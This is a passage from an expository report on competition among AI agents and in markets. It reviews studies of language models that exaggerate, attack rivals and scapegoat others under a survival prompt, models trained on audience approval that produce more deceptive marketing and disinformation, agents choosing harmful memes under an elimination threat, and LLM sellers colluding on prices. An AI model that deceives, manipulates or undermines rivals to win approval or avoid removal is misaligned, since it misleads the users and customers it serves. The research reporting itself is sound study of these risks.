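AI companies' calls in 2026 for a coordinated pace are a current example of the problem. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step on its own and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match it. The other two steps require rivals to take part, which fits the model, in which a team that slows down alone is more likely to lose. These statements show that the companies recognise the incentive, but not how much safety they have given up because of it.

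### Debates with one survivor

Competition can also change how language-model agents argue. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) cites research in which competitive pressure improved agents' communication and performance. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) found the opposite when agents were told that only one of them would survive.

In each round of the debate, every agent read all the earlier proposals and wrote a new one. The prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game in which an evaluator would adopt the single winner's proposal and the losing agent would "be removed from the platform". It also told the agents to put the task first. The researchers compared this with an ordinary debate without the survival prompt. The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, all well behind current models.

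The agents did three kinds of task. In BrowseComp-Plus, they answered hard factual questions that required extensive searching. In Researchy Questions, they wrote research proposals on open-ended topics, and in Persuasion, they wrote short argumentative essays on social issues. A language model rated each text for puffery (exaggerated praise of the agent's own work), inflammatory language, aggression towards rivals and flattery. The competition score below is the average of these four ratings. For the open-ended tasks, the researchers scored quality from 0 to 1 by checking the agents' factual claims against search results.

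| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | Survival prompt and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: competition score | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasion: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Researchy Questions: competition score | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Researchy Questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: competition score | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |

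In the persuasion task, puffery rose from 0.50 to 1.80 and aggression from 0.14 to 1.17, while flattery fell slightly. The share of debates that drifted off topic also rose, from 15% to 81%. On Researchy Questions, however, drift fell from 25% to 17%, so competition doesn't consistently increase it.

The fair judge was another model that scored the proposals after each round and advised the agents how to improve them. It reduced the competitive behaviour on every task and restored some of the lost factuality, but it halved accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus. Ma and colleagues suggest that it made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need. The judge was also told to score how confident each answer seemed and was not given the correct answer, which may have favoured confident mistakes.

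When agents instead voted on which of them had made the worst proposal, they competed less than under the survival prompt alone. But their votes became more strategic as agents were voted out. In the persuasion task, the rating for scapegoating (criticising a rival to save oneself) rose from 0.08 in the first round of voting to 0.42 in the third.

The prompt accounts for almost all of the difference in behaviour, since the same models showed little competitive behaviour in an ordinary debate. They were responding to a description of a contest, not to a reward they had learned to pursue. The experiment tested the prompt only as a whole, so the threat of removal may have mattered less than the instruction to win over an evaluator, since even a mild contest gives agents a reason to praise their own proposals. The rating scheme makes the effect look worse, because it counts treating a rival's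 idea as incomplete or inferior as aggression, and an agent trying to get its proposal chosen has to argue something like that. The loss of factuality is more worrying, because the instructions didn't include it.

### Latency races

Stock traders compete to react first to news. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and public news then raises its value to £10.02. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while others rush to buy at the old price. The exchange handles one message at a time, so one firm comes first even if they all see the news at the same time. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that this rule creates profits from information that everyone has, and that firms then spend money competing for those profits. They estimated that one such opportunity, between S&P 500 futures and a fund tracking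 the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race to act first. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the messages for these orders from the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015. For the average FTSE 100 share, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's lead was most often between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

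The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes total about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The global figure is an extrapolation and ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. Investors pay for the prizes because firms that offer to trade set worse prices to cover their losses in races. The researchers calculate that removing the races, for instance by trading in frequent batch auctions, would cut this trading cost by 17%. For an ordinary saver the amount is tiny, about 50p on a £10,000 trade.

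The public gains almost nothing when a price adjusts a few microseconds sooner, so spending on this kind of speed is almost pure waste. But the $5 billion is the prize, not what firms spend on microwave links, hardware and staff. Six equal firms would spend five-sixths of it, or about $4.2 billion, in a Tullock contest, and all of it in an all-pay auction. The real firms are unequal, and a large lead could reduce their spending, so the race data alone aren't enough to estimate how much of the prize they spend.

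### Bots competing for transaction order

On a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, bots compete to have their transactions processed at the right moment. If a large trade leaves a coin cheaper on one exchange than on another, the first bot to act can profit from the gap. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, bots can see many pending transactions and bid for a place in the processing order, and most losing bids never reach the ledger.

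Base and Optimism are cheaper networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. Bots there send a stream of speculative transactions, each of which checks for a profit when the network runs it and usually finds none. *SoK* (2026), a survey of bots that profit from transaction order, attributes this to low fees and the lack of a public queue of pending transactions.

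Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, explain the volume of these attempts with a model in which anyone can enter. Suppose an opportunity worth r arises at a random point among S attempts, and the next attempt captures it. There are S + 1 equally likely positions for the opportunity, and only the last leaves it unclaimed. The attempts are therefore worth rS/(S + 1) in total, or r/(S + 1) each. If the network has spare capacity and charges a fee f per attempt, bots keep entering until an attempt is worth no more than its fee, which gives

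S = r/f − 1.

An opportunity worth $1 with a fee of 1 cent per attempt attracts 99 attempts, which cost 99 cents in total. Halving the fee raises the number of attempts to 199, but the total cost barely changes, at 99.5 cents. The fees are a transfer to those who run the network, but the computing and storage that failed attempts use are wasted. Halving the fee roughly doubles this waste.

According to Wang and colleagues, these bots used over half of the computation on Base and Optimism in the first quarter of 2025, though only 6% to 12% of their attempts led to a trade. On Base, the computation they used grew 184-fold between a fee-cutting upgrade in March 2024 and June 2025, while everyone else's grew 11-fold. Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it in steps. By the end of February 2026, the bots' share of computation had fallen from 27% to about 10%, and it mostly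 stayed below 10% from March to June. The share rose after two of the fee increases, possibly because volatile prices created more opportunities, so the minimum fee may not explain the whole decline.

Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, counted transactions instead of computation. Between September 2023 and July 2025, 37% of transactions on Base and 24% on Optimism changed nothing in the ledger except the fees paid, compared with 2.6% on Ethereum. Speculative bots accounted for 68% of such transactions on Base and 57% on Optimism, or about 25% and 14% of all transactions.

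Pahari and colleagues also found that the bots lost money on average after fees for failed attempts. Free entry should push profits to zero but not below, so some operators may be overestimating their chances.

### Machine-written job applications

Job applicants compete for a fixed number of places, but their effort can be useful because it helps employers choose. A tailored cover letter signals ability if strong applicants can write one more easily than weak ones. When a language model makes good letters easy for everyone, employers lose this information.

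Suppose five strong and five weak applicants want a job that each values at 30 hours of work. A good letter takes a strong applicant one hour to write and a weak applicant ten. If the employer chooses at random among those who send good letters, only the strong applicants write them, so the employer always hires a strong applicant. Each strong applicant spends one hour on a one-in-five chance of the job, which is worth six hours. A weak applicant who joined them would spend ten hours on a one-in-six chance, which is worth five.

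If a tool lets anyone write a good letter with almost no effort, all ten applicants send one, and the employer picks a weak applicant half the time. The strong applicants save five hours between them. If a strong employee is worth 20 hours more to the employer than a weak one, the employer loses 10 hours on average and total welfare falls by 5 hours. If the difference is only 8 hours, the employer loses 4 hours on average and total welfare rises by 1 hour. Whether the tool does harm depends on how useful the signal was compared with the effort of producing it.

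Employers on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term work, have good reason to want such a signal because they receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of a tool on the site that helped workers write cover letters. Of the workers with access, 62% tried it, and it helped write 17% of all cover letters. Cui and colleagues found that the letters became less informative to employers as AI-assisted writing spread. Employers elsewhere may also face a larger increase in applications, because Freelancer.com limits how many each worker can send. They could also lose more information if they have fewer other credible signals.

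Better letters may not even help the people who send them. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved applicants' letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring them more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more. That gives applicants a new reason to spend time writing, but only if recruiters can tell which letters a person wrote.

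## Costs that fall on people outside the game

The analysis of the commons game includes only the payoffs of the agents that share the resource. The same formula, xᵢ(1 − X), gives seller i's profit in a market where seller i brings xᵢ units at no cost and the price is 1 − X, with X the total on sale. In equilibrium, each of n sellers again chooses 1/(n + 1).

A buyer gains the difference between what a unit is worth to them and what they pay. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 1 and so gains almost X, while the last buyer gains nothing, so buyers gain X/2 per unit on average, or X²/2 in total. The last column of the table also subtracts 0.5 per unit sold for harm to bystanders, such as pollution.

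| Sellers | Price | Joint profit | Buyers' gain | Sellers and buyers | Bystanders included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.139 | 0.347 | 0.486 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 0.413 | 0.496 | 0.041 |

Going from one seller to ten cuts the sellers' joint profit from 0.25 to about 0.08, but buyers gain more than sellers lose, so the combined surplus of buyers and sellers rises from 0.375 to about 0.496. With ten sellers, the price of anarchy is about 3 if only sellers are counted and about 1.01 if buyers are included. If bystanders are included as well, the best output is one half, which is what a single seller would choose, and each additional seller makes the outcome worse.

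The agents' payoffs and choices are the same in all these cases. In a commons, 1 − X falls because overuse spoils the resource, and nobody gains what the users lose. In a market, it falls because buyers pay less.

### Winning an audience by misleading it

Sellers also compete through claims about their products, and a false claim can win a sale. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences and measured how often the trained models misled them. The title refers to blogger Scott Alexander's essay about competition that drives everyone to sacrifice something they value.

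In the experiment's three tasks, models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 members of the public with different life stories, each of whom commented on both and chose one.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model competed against its original version on 1,024 new items, with prompts that included an instruction to stay truthful. El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content.

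The abstract reports 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and, on social media, 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the social media figures come from the same model trained in the same way. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures come from different models. The table gives matched results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the audience chose the trained model's message 55.9% of the time.

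| Task and model | Gain over an even split | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
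| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |

Llama's 14% rise in deceptive sales pitches amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. Disinformation on social media rose more for Qwen, from about 17 posts to 49, but fell for Llama. After training, the two models had similar rates of disinformation, so Qwen's large percentage increase partly reflects its low starting point.

Some of the errors were small. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78 deaths, and another described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The silicone claim could lead someone to buy the wrong case, but the wrong death toll probably did little to win readers.

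Training still made the models more persuasive when El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of with life stories. On average, deceptive marketing rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation did not change. The findings on deceptive marketing and populism are therefore more reliable than those on disinformation. Populist rhetoric also differs from a false claim because some voters may hold the views it expresses.

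El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's product descriptions. Participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive to people, but it does not show that the misleading claims were responsible. At most a few dozen of the 1,024 pitches were misleading, so most of the gain must have come from pitches that the check did not flag.

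### Competition or the pursuit of approval

The experiment does not isolate the effect of competition. During training, both messages came from the same model, which learned to imitate the one the audience chose. A monopolist could train its model the same way by testing two versions of an advertisement. The main experiments do not include a model trained on approval of one message at a time, such as individual ratings, so they cannot show whether choosing between rivals makes the harm worse.

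Competition may give firms a reason to train their models in ways that win customers but produce more false claims. Suppose two sellers split 100 customers evenly, and every customer will buy from one of them. If only one seller trains its model this way, it might get 56 customers and leave its rival with 44. If both do, they are back to 50 each, but customers see more false claims. Each seller is better off training whatever the other does, even though neither ends up with more customers than before. A monopolist would gain nothing from the training, because all 100 customers would buy from it anyway.

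Some of the harm from this contest falls on customers. But this depends on the number of sales being fixed. If persuasive claims also bring in new customers, even a monopolist has a reason to mislead customers.

Competition can also discourage false claims, because rivals can expose them and disappointed customers can buy elsewhere. The simulated customers never received the watch case, so they could not return it or warn anyone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise false claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. The experiment is therefore most relevant where customers cannot check a claim even after buying, or where checking costs more than the product is worth.

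### When harmful choices do not pay

In another simulated competition for an audience, harmful content usually lowered the competitors' scores. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents chose memes about real viral events and posted them to online communities for points called karma. Ten agents, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, competed in a tournament where they could see one another's scores. Nine would have finished with more karma if each of their harmful choices had earned as much as their own funny choices did on average.

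The winner, Qwen3-235B, chose harmful memes 21.7% of the time and earned 74,309 karma. Gemma3-27B chose them 91.7% of the time and came last with 32,465.

The scoring rules explain why harm did not pay. Each meme has a base value b, and a meme posted in a suitable community earns 6b. The simulation removes a harmful meme with probability 30%, in which case the agent earns nothing and loses 4b. The expected payoff is therefore

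0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b,

half of what a funny meme with the same base value earns. Harmful memes have a somewhat higher base value on average, 850 compared with 757, but not enough to make up for this. Sakib and colleagues calculated the expected payoff of the best harmful and best funny meme for each of 98 events.

| Chance of removal | Best harmful meme, average | Best funny meme, average | Events where harm pays less |
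|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,756 | 5,425 | 70 of 98 |
| 30% | 2,854 | 5,425 | 98 of 98 |
| 50% | 951 | 5,425 | 98 of 98 |

Without removal, the harmful meme would still have earned less karma in 39 events, but it would have earned more in most of the others. El and Zou's simulation had no moderator and no penalty for false claims, so a misleading message hurt its sender only if the audience disliked it. Removal and the penalty make the agent that causes the harm bear some of the consequences, but neither covers the harm to the people a meme mocks, which the karma totals leave out.

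The two experiments also differed in how the agents came to make harmful choices. El and Zou's models learned from winning messages, so they could learn to mislead only if the audience rewarded misleading messages. The *MemeEconomy* agents had no such training and seem to have assumed that offensive content would be popular. Most of their harmful choices gave them lower payoffs than they could have had, so the tournament result was not an equilibrium.

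Stronger penalties did not correct the mistake either. When Sakib and colleagues told agents that the chance of removal was 50% instead of 30%, harmful choices did not fall. In the tournament, agents chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. This comparison exaggerates any reaction to removal, because the agents that choose harmful memes most often also account for more of the removals.

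An elimination rule did affect the agents' choices. In a separate test with three models, Sakib and colleagues varied the parts of a high-pressure prompt one at a time. Calmly telling agents that they would be eliminated if they missed a target of 50,000 karma raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8% (95% interval for the increase, 1.0 to 17.3 percentage points). Telling them to pursue karma aggressively, using threatening language, or raising the target did not increase harmful choices.

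This test goes further than *The Hunger Game Debate*, which tested its survival prompt only as a whole. But an agent in this test had to reach a fixed target rather than beat a rival, so the result is more about the threat of elimination than about competition. Such a threat can make gambling rational for an agent that would otherwise miss the target, but in this test the funny memes offered better average returns with less risk.

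The agents usually identified the harm when they had nothing at stake. When shown 92 of the memes outside the market, they classified 81 as harmful, but under pressure inside the market they mentioned a risk for only 49. When they advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they mentioned risks more often but still recommended harmful memes 9.1 percentage points more often than they had chosen them for themselves.

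The researchers reviewed by hand 380 of the choices counted as harmful, and judged 152 to be harmful and 228 merely edgy. They also chose the removal rate to create tension between risk and reward, not to match a real platform. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can misjudge what will be rewarded, but weak evidence about how often harm is rewarded online.

### Competing for attention

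Social media platforms compete for users' time, and creators compete for places in users' feeds. A platform that ranks posts by the reactions they are likely to attract gives creators a reason to provoke reactions, including anger. Much of the harm falls on users and the people they argue about.

Field studies support parts of this account. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking system chose for users with those in a chronological feed. The system favoured posts that were angrier and more hostile to political opponents, and users said they did not prefer the political posts it selected.

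Creators may also adapt to the ranking. After Facebook began giving more weight to comments and shares in 2018, European political parties told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. However, the parties may have wanted to blame Facebook for choices they would have made anyway.

A large experiment during the 2020 US election, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023), had more mixed results. Researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and their political attitudes did not measurably change.

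The drop in time users spend on the platform may explain why a platform would hesitate to abandon engagement ranking if its rivals kept it, since its users might go to them. But these studies compare ranking systems, not markets with more or less competition. A monopoly platform that sells advertising also profits when users stay longer, so it might choose engagement ranking as well.

### Higher prices without collusion

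The market table assumed that competing sellers choose at the same time. In practice, some online retailers change prices many times a day and others once a week. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when the firms are competing.

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells 12 − 3p + 2r units. Its most profitable price is 2 + r/3, so if both firms set prices at the same time, both charge 3 in equilibrium. Now suppose firm 1 sets its price for a week and firm 2 can respond at once.

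| Situation | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same moment | 3, 3 | 27, 27 |
| Firm 1 slow, firm 2 fast | 3.43, 3.14 | 27.4, 29.6 |
| Highest joint profit | 6, 6 | 36, 36 |

If firm 1 raises its price by 1, firm 2's best response is to raise its own by 1/3. Firm 1 therefore loses fewer customers than it would if firm 2's price stayed fixed, so it charges more. Firm 2 undercuts it, but still charges more than 3. Neither firm punishes or rewards the other. Both earn more than they would at equal speeds, and their customers pay higher prices.

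The slow firm may have little reason to catch up, because its profit would fall from 27.4 to 27 if it adopted software that only matched its rival's speed. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, makes the same point about Brown and MacKay's model, in which a firm may prefer to stay slow even though it earns less than its faster rival.

Prices in online shops fit this pattern. According to a working version of *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, a retailer that updated its prices daily charged 10% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and retailers that updated weekly charged about 30% more. Retailers with slower technology may also differ in other ways, such as service or customer loyalty, so the price gaps alone don't show that slower updates caused the higher prices.

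Collusion, by contrast, harms customers through too little competition, and a firm that undercut its rival would help them. Suppose both firms in the example charge 6. A firm that cuts its price to 4 raises its profit from 36 to 48 a day until its rival reacts. If the firms then return to competitive prices, it earns 27 a day, 9 less than before the cut. If the rival notices after a week, the firm has earned an extra 84, and more than nine days of lower profits cancel that gain. If the rival notices after an hour, the firm has earned an extra 0.5, and about 80 minutes of lower profits cancel it. Fast monitoring can therefore keep prices at 6 without any agreement between the firms.

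High prices can also arise by mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) models firms that each estimate demand from their own past prices and sales while ignoring their rivals. It proves that if the firms start by trying prices in a similar range, they can all end up charging more than the competitive price. In the numerical example, an extreme case occurs if the two firms' prices happen to move together. Each firm then sees its sales fall by only 1 unit when its price rises by 1, instead of the 3 it would lose by raising its price alone. A firm that believed this would charge 6, the collusive price, even if it did not expect its rival to punish a price cut.

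Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) defines algorithmic collusion as prices that differ from the one-shot equilibrium and that learning algorithms reach without anyone programming them to. Huang and colleagues also require each agent to expect a response that makes undercutting unprofitable. Customers pay the same high price either way, but the remedies differ. Slowing firms' reactions might break up collusion that depends on quick punishment, but it would not correct a mistaken estimate of demand.

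### German petrol stations

The best field evidence on pricing software comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices publicly. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the accepted paper by two of the researchers, reports that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. A margin is the price minus the station's costs, so the pump price rises by a much smaller percentage. If a station earned 10 cents on a litre that sold for €1.40, a 40% higher margin would raise the price by 4 cents, or about 3%.

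The researchers could not see which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its prices, and how strongly or quickly it responded to rivals, oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

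Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect demand to grow, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted. This method works only if brand-wide adoption affects a station's margins through the software alone, which might not hold if, for example, the brand introduced a new loyalty scheme at the same time.

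Better demand forecasts probably don't explain the higher margins, because stations without local rivals would have gained from them too, and they did not. The stations' reactions also point to weaker competition. In markets where all had adopted, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A rival that expects its cut to be matched immediately has little to gain from making it.

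This pattern does not fit a speed advantage, which should raise prices when only one station has the software. But the pattern does not prove that the algorithms learned to collude, because programs that automatically match price cuts could have the same effect. Brown and MacKay also show that competing firms' pricing rules can raise prices without collusion. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands. They add that adopting the software independently would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, because enforcement has focused on explicit communication.

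The stations may also have used the same software supplier, which could then coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov note that US tenants and hotel guests alleged this kind of coordination in lawsuits over shared pricing software in 2022 and 2023. The German data do not show which supplier each station used, so researchers cannot tell from them whether a shared supplier coordinated prices or independent programs reacted to one another.

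### Language models as sellers

Huang and colleagues gave three language-model sellers identical goods that cost 10 each to supply. In each of ten rounds, every seller posted a price and could send a message to the others, and the seller with the lowest price made the sale. Competition should push the price close to 10. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more.

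With a basic prompt, one of five runs met this standard. When the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns, none of the five did. When it added a patient, reward-seeking personality to that advice, three did. Even if the personality made no difference, a gap at least that large between the last two prompts would appear about one time in six. None of the prompts mentioned collusion.

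The test also doesn't fully apply the study's own definition of collusion, because it records high or rising prices without checking whether a seller that undercut the others would have ended up worse off. A run in which prices rose because the sellers were slow to learn would count as collusion. Because the sellers could message one another, any agreement they reached would resemble an ordinary cartel more than the silent coordination that regulators worry about.

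Real markets often have more than three sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by different language models, notes that collusion is harder to sustain among more firms, both in theory and in laboratory experiments with people. In the simulations reported in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), prices moved towards the competitive level as the number of learning algorithms grew. Some groups still kept prices above that level, but the prices were lower than with fewer sellers.

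## Outcomes skewed across groups

When a seller raises its price by a pound and the customer still buys, the seller gains a pound and the customer loses one. Their combined payoff stays the same, so such transfers affect neither welfare nor the price of anarchy. An equilibrium can therefore be efficient and still leave one group with almost nothing.

### Measuring the split

Suppose four drivers use a one-lane bridge, two from the north bank and two from the south. Each bank has one lorry and one car, and each lorry meets the other bank's car once a day. If one driver goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 9 and the one who waits gets 1. If both go, they block each other and get 0 each. If both wait, they get 2 each.

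A driver who expects the other to go does best by waiting, and one who expects the other to wait does best by going. Any rule that settles who goes first is therefore an equilibrium once everyone expects it. Here are three such rules:

| Who goes first | North's lorry, car | South's lorry, car | Gap between group means | Worse-off group's mean | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners | 9, 9 | 1, 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.4 |
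| Lorries | 9, 1 | 9, 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Whoever arrives first | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last row gives averages, assuming each driver is equally likely to arrive first. The payoffs add up to 20 under every rule, the highest possible total, and no rule Pareto-dominates another.

The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two members' payoffs, divided by twice the mean payoff:

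G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where n is the number of members and x̄ their mean payoff. It is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one member of a large population gets everything. When northerners go first, eight of the 16 ordered pairs of drivers differ by 8, so G is 64/(2 × 16 × 5), or 0.4.

When lorries go first, the gap between the banks is zero because each bank has one winner and one loser. Comparing lorry drivers with car drivers would give a gap of 8, so the result depends on which groups the researcher chooses. The Gini coefficient can be calculated without choosing groups, but it doesn't show who is losing. The gap and the Gini coefficient would both be zero if every driver got 1, even though no driver would be better off. Checking the worse-off group's payoff helps researchers avoid mistaking that result for an improvement.

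The payoffs must also measure something that people want. The favoured group in Johnson's experiment scored well mainly by holding back, so its points overstated its access to the resource. Some unequal rules, such as letting an ambulance cross first, are also justified.

### Better agents get better prices

When people delegate their bargaining to AI agents, some may do better than others because their agents differ. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of advantage: having an agent at all, having a good one, and being able to run many.

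*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) measured the effect of agent quality by having language models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost. The study treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones, and compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

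| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | – |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0% to 5.1% | up 1% to 2% |
| Strong | Weak | 11.3% to 17.4% | down 7% to 14% |

The 7% to 14% in the last row is the fall in what buyers paid, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as sellers earning less. Profit falls by a larger percentage because the seller's costs stay the same. If an item retails at $100 and costs $70 wholesale, a 6.1% discount leaves a profit of $23.90, while a 17.4% discount leaves $12.60, or 47% less. The average payment in the baseline was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates the dollar figures, and the percentage fall for a telephone could be quite different.

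The seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discounts won by the best and worst buyer models differed by only 2.6 percentage points, but when it was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. A shopper with a weak agent may therefore lose less than a small shop with a weak agent.

A good agent can widen the gap between rich and poor users even if it saves them only a small percentage, because it costs the same for both. Suppose it costs $240 a year and saves its user 2% on purchases. A household that spends $50,000 through its agent saves $1,000, or $760 after paying for the agent. One that spends $8,000 would save only $160, which is less than the agent costs, so it keeps the weaker agent.

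A larger spending limit did not help buyers in the experiment, though. Their agents tended to accept the seller's price once they could afford it, and the average discount differed by nearly nine points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. Some of this difference probably arises because an agent with little money can accept only a low price. Users with little money risked having their agents overspend. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1, and no model did so when the budget covered the retail price.

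### A market in an office

Those negotiations were all simulated, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents negotiated over real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting them.

The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, in which people exchanged the goods.

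For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Some of those extra deals may have created new value, and others may simply have taken trade away from people with Haiku.

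The estimates have some weaknesses. The agents chose which deals to make, so Opus may have looked better partly because it found better opportunities. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, and the market was not very competitive.

People with weaker agents barely noticed their disadvantage. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Participants also saw all four sets of results before rating the runs. An ordinary user would see only their own agent's deal, and so would have even less chance of noticing a loss.

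### The stronger model does not always win

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that general capability poorly predicts which agent wins a negotiation when the agents come from different companies. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and total price of a supply contract. The buyer knew how much demand to expect, but the seller did not.

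Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually took more of the surplus. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Between models from different companies, bargaining habits could matter more than capability. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to other companies' models. When models negotiated against their own kind, buyers received an average of 70% with Qwen, 50% with Google's Gemini and 40% with OpenAI's models.

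Two equally capable agents can therefore produce a lopsided split, and users may be unable to tell how their own agent tends to negotiate. Greater capability did protect users from outright losses. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

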